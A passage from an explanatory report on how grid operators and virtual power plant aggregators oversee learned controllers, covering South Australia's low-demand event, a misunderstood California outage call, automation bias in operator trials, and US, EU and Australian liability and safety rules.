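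Staff at SA Power Networks could see actual demand, and AEMO had told them about the 400 MW floor in the preceding months, so they concluded that an instruction was coming. At about 14:20, they had relevant agents disconnect roughly 14 MW of rooftop solar under a South Australian rule that had applied to new and upgraded systems since September 2020. AEMO's forecast fell below the floor at 14:30. AEMO instructed ElectraNet at 14:31, 48 minutes after demand had dropped below 400 MW and stayed there. ElectraNet called SA Power Networks three minutes later.

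From 14:38, SA Power Networks turned off another 17 MW by direct remote control of larger systems. It removed about 40 MW more by deliberately raising the voltage at substations, within safe limits, until the protection in some inverters disconnected them. The same kind of protection contributed to the Iberian blackout. Net demand was back above 400 MW at 14:43, and SA Power Networks had restored all the panels by 16:45.

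The total was about 71 MW, though AEMO had ordered a minimum level of demand rather than a particular cut. The figures are estimates. SA Power Networks calculated the 14 MW from the rated capacity of the disconnected panels. It now multiplies such figures by 0.73 to reflect the panels' likely output, which would reduce the 14 MW to about 10 MW.

No customer lost power, and AEMO later concluded that the grid had remained secure throughout. The floor included a safety margin, and little power was flowing between South Australia and Victoria, so a separation would have been less disruptive than the planners had allowed for. AEMO estimated that demand would have fallen to around 300 MW without the cuts.

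SA Power Networks had never used the relevant agents before, so it used them first, while the methods it knew better were still available if the agents failed. This was sensible, and a controller trained to minimise response time might not have done the same. For later events, the company decided to start with direct control of the larger systems.

AEMO has since changed the procedure so that low actual demand can also trigger an instruction. It added a 100 MW buffer to the forecast trigger and replaced the fixed floor with one that depends on conditions. With the old floor, the buffer would have triggered an instruction by noon, since the 12:00 forecast for 13:00 was 480 MW. AEMO accepts that the buffer will sometimes trigger instructions that prove unnecessary.

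### A misunderstood call in California

Acting early helped in South Australia, but in California it left customers without power unnecessarily. On 6 September 2022, during a record heatwave, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) declared its highest level of energy emergency at 17:17. At 17:53 it called the dispatch centre of the Northern California Power Agency, which serves several cities that run their own electricity networks. The dispatcher understood the call as a request to cut 46.02 MW of demand.

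CAISO had told the agency only to prepare for a cut, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Back from the edge’*. The dispatcher began arranging outages with six cities: Alameda, Lodi, Santa Clara, Palo Alto, Healdsburg and Ukiah. The misunderstanding became clear only when the dispatcher called CAISO to report that the outages had started.

Alameda cut off 1,400 customers from 18:05 to 19:05, according to SFist's *Alameda, Healdsburg, and Palo Alto Lost Power Over Miscommunication, Blackouts Weren't Ordered* (2022). The outage began 12 minutes after CAISO's call. Palo Alto cut off about 1,700 customers and told the public the state had required it, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mistake leads to blackout in Palo Alto* (2022). The total number of customers affected is unclear. The agency said no outage lasted more than an hour.

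The mistaken outages may have helped keep the grid stable, as CBS News' *Mistaken power outages may have "inadvertently" helped prevent rolling blackouts* suggests, but only slightly, because 46 MW was a tiny share of the state's demand that evening. CAISO never had to order rolling blackouts.

AI is not blamed for the mistake in any of these accounts. An approval step might not have prevented it, because a person did approve the action, but with the wrong information. Repeating the order back could have helped if the dispatcher had repeated the action as well as the amount, since "cut 46 MW" and "prepare to cut 46 MW" contain the same number. A digital message could have a separate field for "prepare" or "act now" and require a second code before anyone disconnects customers. These precautions would also suit messages between a bulk system operator and a VPP, where software might carry out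 a wrong order in seconds instead of 12 minutes.

### Checking a model's advice

Operators who receive recommendations from a learned model can make two opposite mistakes. The first, called automation bias, is to accept bad advice without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the computer raised no alarm. The second is to reject good advice. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) link automation bias to too much trust in a system and the rejection of good advice to too little.

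Human review can make decisions worse. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the right ones, so the review prevents 10 mistakes and introduces about 29. Review is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the wrong one could overload a line.

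Review is much more useful in a storm. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same operator would catch 100 of them and reject only 24 good ones. But after seeing the model do well on hundreds of mild evenings, an operator may check it less carefully and catch fewer than half of its mistakes.

There is very little direct evidence from grid operators. Wenskovitch and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, ran a pilot with one participant. The task was contingency analysis, which means checking whether losing any single piece of equipment would push the grid outside its limits and deciding how to prevent that. Operators normally rely on set procedures and experience for this, but in the pilot an early version of a neural network called ACAT recommended what to do.

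The participant wore a harness that recorded heartbeats, because the time between beats tends to vary less as mental workload rises. The researchers also used questionnaires about workload and trust. They scored performance by how long the participant took, how much the participant changed the grid to solve the problem, and how far the grid remained outside its limits.

None of those three scores directly measures how many wrong recommendations an operator accepts. An operator could reach a quick, tidy solution by checking carefully or by accepting good advice without checking it. With one participant, the pilot also can't separate the tool's effect from that person's habits. It is useful as a trial of the method, which is how the paper presents it, but it can't show that operators catch a model's mistakes.

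A better test would include deliberately wrong recommendations and a comparison group without the tool. If 20 operators each saw 10 wrong recommendations and accepted 30% of them overall, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, assuming all 200 decisions were independent. It would be larger in practice because some people are consistently more careful than others. Operators might also do better in the test than at work, because participants in an experiment may expect errors and look for them. At work, if a tool gives ten recommendations a shift and is wrong once in 200, an operator sees a wrong one about once in 20 shifts.

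Language models have even less support from operator trials. Choi and colleagues describe eGridGPT, a system from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that would combine a language model with a simulated copy of the grid to advise control-room staff. They warn that the model could hallucinate, or produce false statements, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight. They survey possible uses but do not measure whether operators can spot hallucinations. Oversight could be harder with a language model than with a simple forecast, because the model can give a fluent reason for a wrong recommendation.

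The South Australian event partly resembles automation bias. At 14:00, AEMO had a measurement of 365 MW and a forecast of 406 MW, and because of the forecast it did not issue an instruction. However, a written procedure required staff to use the forecast, and AEMO's review found that they had followed it correctly. The fault was in the procedure, so the event doesn't show how much the operators trusted the forecasting software.

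Much of the other evidence comes from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still have flown safely. The accident is a standard example of how hard it can be to take over suddenly from automation. But pilots sit at the controls and may have only seconds to react, whereas a VPP dispatcher often has minutes and has to work through several other organisations. Evidence from aviation can help identify what to look for in a control room, but its error rates don't apply to VPP dispatch.

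### Too many alarms and too little practice

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and increased mental load on operators among the problems that machine learning might ease. Machine learning tools can also make these problems worse. For example, software that checks every five minutes whether conditions are outside a controller's training data, and wrongly raises an alert in 2% of checks, would produce nearly six false alerts a day. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 50 days, only about one alert in 300 is real, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them.

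As with missed heartbeats, waiting for three unusual results in a row would reduce false alerts but delay a real warning, here by ten minutes. It may be better to tighten the fleet's limits automatically after the first unusual result and call a person only if the condition continues. A false alert would then reduce revenue slightly without interrupting anyone.

Staff also lose practice when software handles almost every event. Suppose a learned controller needs a person to take over once a year. With five teams working in shifts, each team would take over once in five years on average, probably in bad weather. The events themselves can also be rare. Culler and colleagues report that Voltus, an American aggregator, had only one large emergency dispatch from PJM in the six years before 2025, then at least eight in 2025. Someone who joined after the first dispatch could have worked there for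 years before seeing another.

Some programmes give staff regular practice during normal operation. Culler and colleagues describe one at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, that delivered an average of 27 MW for two hours a day on 90 consecutive days in summer 2023. Daily dispatch keeps staff familiar with the equipment and shows them what a normal dispatch looks like, but it doesn't teach them what to do when the forecast is wrong or half the fleet stops reporting.

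### What would help operators

Showing the uncertainty in a forecast would have been useful in South Australia. At 14:00 the demand forecast was 406 MW, 6 MW above the floor, which counted as safe under the procedure. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 MW (an invented figure), there was about a 45% chance that demand would be below the floor. An operator is much more likely to act on "45% chance" than on "406 MW". AEMO's 100 MW buffer allows for this uncertainty with a fixed rule. With the same assumed errors, when the forecast is 500 MW, there is only about a 2% chance that demand will be below 400 MW.

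The display still depends on the model behind it. A range that is too narrow on stormy days could make an operator more confident in a bad forecast than a single number would, so the screen should also show current measurements and recent forecast errors next to the forecast. At 14:00, it would have shown that demand was already 35 MW below the floor and that the forecast made an hour earlier had been wrong by 116 MW.

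Drills are most useful if they include the organisations that would have to work together. An exercise confined to the aggregator's office would not reveal that a warning takes two hours to reach the local network company, or that two dispatchers understand the same words differently. Some drills should also include wrong recommendations from the model, without staff being told which ones are wrong. The aggregator can then count how many of them staff accept, a figure the published pilot does not provide.

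A manual mode for a VPP could divide 10,000 batteries into 20 groups, since a dispatcher can't control them one at a time. The dispatcher would have a few commands for each group, such as "discharge at half power", "hold" or "save for backup". The devices' own limits and fallback modes would remain active. If staff ran the fleet this way on one evening a month, five teams would each get two or three turns a year. Some of those evenings should be hot, because practice in mild weather covers only the easiest part of the job. If manual control delivered 5% less than the usual 38.25 MW, output would fall by about 1.9 MW on each practice evening.

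Practice with individual events won't help staff notice gradual changes. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate for companies that run critical infrastructure, lists model drift among the risks. If a forecast becomes 0.2 MW worse each week, no single evening looks unusual, but after a year the error has grown by about 10 MW. Somebody outside the control room has to compare forecasts with results over months and tell the dispatchers when to trust the model less.

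The dispatcher on duty also needs permission to use the stop button. Stopping a learned controller during an event may make the aggregator miss its promised delivery and pay a penalty, so a dispatcher who is unsure may wait for a manager. Written conditions for stopping, such as three frozen data feeds or output 10 MW away from the plan, would let the dispatcher act without first proving that the controller is wrong.

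## Who must show that the system is safe, and who answers when it fails

A dispatcher deciding whether to stop a controller may have to choose between risking a penalty for the aggregator and risking damage to someone else's transformer. Contracts and several bodies of law determine who pays and who should have tested the software beforehand, but those laws were mostly written for power stations, appliances or AI in general.

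### One failed dispatch in the United States

Suppose the fleet of 10,000 batteries is committed to delivering 34.4 MW from 18:00 to 20:00 but delivers 24 MW, because a model licensed from another company overestimated how many batteries would be charged. At 20:00 the software recharges them all at once. On one street this overloads a transformer, which fails and leaves 40 homes without power.

The battery maker has probably met its obligations, because its inverters passed their tests and carried out the software's commands. It could have been liable under state product law if a battery had failed to carry out a command or had caught fire.

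The model's supplier answers mainly to the aggregator, under their contract. Neither the federal market rules nor the grid reliability standards described below require the supplier to test the model in a heatwave or to report errors. If the contract doesn't guarantee accuracy on extreme days, the aggregator will probably bear the loss from the model's errors on those days.

The aggregator owes its buyer 20.8 MWh. At an illustrative penalty of $1,000 per MWh, it pays $20,800, or about $2 per battery, too little to fund much testing. It may also pay nothing, as PJM's aggregators did in June 2025.

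The local utility has to replace the transformer and restore the supply. The Dartmouth Irving Institute's *Viewpoints on Distributed Energy Resources* explains that American utilities have a legal duty to serve their customers reliably, and that state regulators can penalise them for failing. To recover the cost from the aggregator, the utility would have to show that the recharging caused the failure. The aggregator could reply that nobody told it the transformer's limit. A written operating envelope would make this dispute much easier to settle.

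The system operator covers the missing 10.4 MW from reserve. The incident would be far too small to meet the main size thresholds for a federal disturbance report, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of demand for more than 15 minutes, or an outage of at least an hour for more than 50,000 customers. A learned model could therefore cause many failures of this size without any public record of them, which may be one reason there is so little field evidence.

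### What Order 2222 requires

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, issued Order 2222 in September 2020. The order requires market operators under FERC's jurisdiction to let groups of small devices sell energy, capacity and other grid services. Joule Post's *FERC Order 2222 Opens Wholesale Markets to Home Solar and Batteries* (2026) calculates that nine of Tesla's newest home batteries would reach the 100 kW minimum size that operators may set for a group.

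According to NERC's *Reducing DER Variability and Uncertainty Impacts on the Bulk Power System*, the order makes the aggregator the market operator's single point of contact, responsible for managing, dispatching, metering and settling its devices. The aggregator in the example therefore can't refer the market operator to the model's supplier or to the 10,000 households. State and local authorities set the technical rules for connecting each device, which are outside FERC's jurisdiction.

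The order does not require anyone to test how a controller performs in storms. Culler and colleagues also point out that it sets no cybersecurity requirements, leaving those to states and utilities.

Rollout has been slow. These were the positions in November 2026:

| Market operator | Status |
|---|---|
| California ISO | Completed in November 2024 |
| ISO New England | Registration opened on 1 November 2026 |
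| New York ISO | Partly open since April 2024, full compliance due by 31 December 2026 |
| PJM | Capacity participation from February 2027, for delivery from June 2028; full model from February 2028 |
| MISO (central states) | Enrolment in June 2029, energy markets in January 2030, capacity in June 2030 |
| SPP (Great Plains) | Proposed for the second quarter of 2030 |

Most of these dates come from Joule Post, a minor outlet, but better-placed sources support several of them. ISO New England had announced the same start date in July, and PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports that FERC approved PJM's delay to February 2028. The SPP date comes from Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*, which puts MISO's completion in June 2029, the month enrolment is due to begin. ERCOT is outside the order because FERC does not regulate the Texas market.

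In much of the country, then, the example fleet would still operate under older demand response rules or a contract with a utility, and its duties would depend on those.

Even where the order is in force, it leaves gaps between the aggregator and the local utility. PNNL's *FERC Order 2222 & DER Policy and Implementation Report* (2026) finds that neither FERC nor the market operators' filings give specific directives on how the two should communicate, and it calls for states to act. However, *Tracker Report March 2025* (2025) describes a MISO rule requiring utilities that override a device to tell the aggregator, which would let the aggregator distinguish an override from a fault in its own software. In October 2026, California ordered its three large investor-owned utilities to develop a joint framework for coordinating DERs (Martucci, 2026, *California orders utilities to develop joint DER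 orchestration framework*).

### Mandatory standards that stop short of home batteries

NERC's reliability standards bind the companies it registers, and it can fine them up to $1.54 million per violation per day. Owners and operators of solar, wind and battery plants had to register by 15 May 2026 if a plant was rated at 20 MVA or more (roughly 20 MW) and connected at 60 kV or higher, according to pv magazine USA's *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026). The example fleet has a nominal capacity of 50 MW, but each battery connects at household voltage, so this requirement does not cover it.

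NERC's *Cyber Security for Distributed Energy Resources and DER Aggregators* (2022) acknowledged that NERC's registration criteria did not address aggregators, and said this would be a reliability and security gap if aggregators came to control large numbers of devices. NERC's cybersecurity standards also generally do not apply to equipment on local networks. The gap seems to have remained as of January 2026, when a NERC vice president listed "third-party operators" among the parts of the system outside the standards for medium- and high-impact equipment, according to the American Public Power Association.

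Regulators have moved faster on data centres. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to produce standards and registration rules for large computing loads by the end of the year (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The draft standards covered loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. These standards would not cover a battery fleet that can swing by 76.5 MW, even though that exceeds the 50 MW threshold for data centres.

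In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC approved new security rules because a coordinated attack on many low-impact facilities could do far more harm than an attack on one. The same reasoning applies to home batteries, but the rules bind only registered companies.

To get better data, NERC has also asked FERC to approve a formal definition of a DER and revised standards for the data that planners and operators collect. In a letter to an industry standards board, Harkness (2026), NERC's director of engineering, supported a shared registry of DERs. This could reduce errors like the outdated solar capacity figures described earlier, but it would not test a controller.

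In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published principles for using AI in industrial control. The principles advise companies to ask suppliers what AI their products contain, keep people accountable for decisions and make sure systems can fail safely. They are voluntary, so an aggregator could ignore them without breaking any rule, though a buyer could write them into its contract.

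### What an inverter's certificate covers

IEEE 1547-2018 is a standard for generators and batteries connected to local electricity networks. It specifies, among other things, how an inverter must respond to abnormal voltage and frequency. A companion document, IEEE 1547.1, sets out the tests, and a laboratory certifies the product under a safety standard, UL 1741. NERC explains that IEEE standards are voluntary until an authority, such as a state utility commission, adopts them.

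The certificate covers only one device. A laboratory can show that an inverter disconnects at the right voltage or limits its output on command, but not whether the software will give 10,000 inverters a sensible command. In the failed dispatch, every battery recharged within its rating, and the overload came from when and where they recharged. The certificate also does not cover the forecasting model, which the supplier might retrain every month without touching the inverter.

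Security certification has the same limit. The 2018 standard contained no cybersecurity requirements, and in 2022 UL was preparing a separate certificate to cover them. NERC warned that the protections on a certified device may still be switched off after installation, and that certifying devices does not secure the aggregator's own systems.

### Is a VPP controller high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

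The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest operating duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems and includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

A controller that only charges batteries when electricity is cheap performs no safety function. Recital 55 of the Act also supports excluding it from the definition of a safety component. The recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, and a VPP can't function without its dispatch software. But the second half of the definition could cover a controller whose errors overload transformers. Whether a controller qualifies probably depends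 on its intended use and on what other protection exists. A price-trading controller behind a reliable filter is unlikely to qualify, but one that a network company relies on to prevent overloads probably would.

A learned action filter is the clearest case, since its purpose is to keep the network within its limits. A filter made only of fixed rules written by people would probably not count as AI, so the Act gives developers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the last check simple.

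If the controller is high-risk, its provider has several duties:

- Under Article 9, it must manage risks throughout the system's life and test against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.
- Under Article 14, it must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override it and stop it.
- Under Article 15, it must achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must address feedback loops, such as a forecast trained on demand that the VPP itself has changed.

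For this class, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. An aggregator that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. An aggregator can become the provider if it substantially modifies the system, so retraining a purchased model on data from its own fleet could shift the provider's responsibilities to the aggregator.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Controllers already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers will have to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A two-hour shortfall of 10.4 MW would be unlikely to qualify.

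Other EU laws apply to aggregators more directly. The 2019 electricity directive makes them financially responsible for the imbalances they cause. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive explicitly covers companies that provide aggregation, demand response or storage, generally if they are at least medium-sized, and requires them to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. A new product liability directive treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A household could claim for an appliance damaged by defective software, but the directive would not cover the aggregator's market penalty or damage to the utility's transformer.

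### Australia's emergency controls and voluntary dispatch

Australian rules focus on ensuring that somebody can turn rooftop solar down in an emergency. South Australia does this through its system of relevant agents, and Victoria extended its emergency backstop to new household systems in October 2024. These rules mainly place duties on owners, installers, agents and network companies. They don't require an aggregator to show that its battery software performs well on an ordinary evening or in a storm.

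A 2024 rule from the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the national market's rules, goes further by allowing an aggregator to have its fleet scheduled in the market much like a power station from May 2027. An aggregator that opts in will have to submit bids and follow dispatch targets, which should reduce the price swings that arise when fleets react to a forecast on their own. But participation is voluntary, so an aggregator with an unpredictable controller can stay out.

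### Should aggregators have stricter duties?

The security argument for stricter duties is based on scale. NERC reasons that an intruder in one household device can do little to the wider grid, whereas an intruder in an aggregator's platform could affect hundreds or thousands of devices. Culler and colleagues recommend protecting the links between VPP platforms and grid operators about as well as medium-impact grid equipment. The same argument applies to a faulty model, which can also misdirect the whole fleet.

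Utilities also say they bear risks that others create. In the Dartmouth Irving Institute article, Bryant Komo of Hawaiian Electric says that 100 MW of enrolled batteries may deliver only 60 to 80 MW, because some aren't fully charged and some customers opt out. His figures are a rough illustration, but they are close to the 62% to 72% that PJM measured in June 2025. Utilities also have a commercial interest, since the article acknowledges that other companies' DERs reduce utility earnings by displacing equipment that utilities could own.

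Aggregators argue that restrictive rules keep useful capacity out. Voltus asked FERC to require an interim route into MISO's market, but *Tracker Report September 2025* (2025) records that FERC rejected its arguments in July 2025, leaving MISO free to work towards 2030. Leap has made a similar complaint about California's counting rules. Neither case concerned safety testing, so they show the effect of market barriers more clearly than the effect of a test. A closer example is New York's technical rule that only devices of at least 10 kW can enter its market, which according to Joule Post excludes most home systems.

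In a 2022 paper, NERC rejected extending its cybersecurity standards to individual DERs and their owners as a short-term solution, because there are too many of them. That objection is much weaker for aggregators, because there are far fewer of them.

Cost is a better objection, particularly for small firms. If testing and audits cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), an aggregator with 10,000 homes would pay $50 per home, while one with 250,000 would pay $2. Some programmes pay each customer about $50 a year, so the smaller aggregator might have to close or sell to a larger one, which would put more homes on one platform.

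A threshold based on the total power under common control would avoid much of this. Setting it at 20 MW, the existing threshold for inverter plants, would cover the example fleet and exempt a group of nine home batteries. Regulators would need to total the power by software platform as well as by company. Otherwise, five aggregators with 15 MW each could all stay exempt while running the same model on the same servers.
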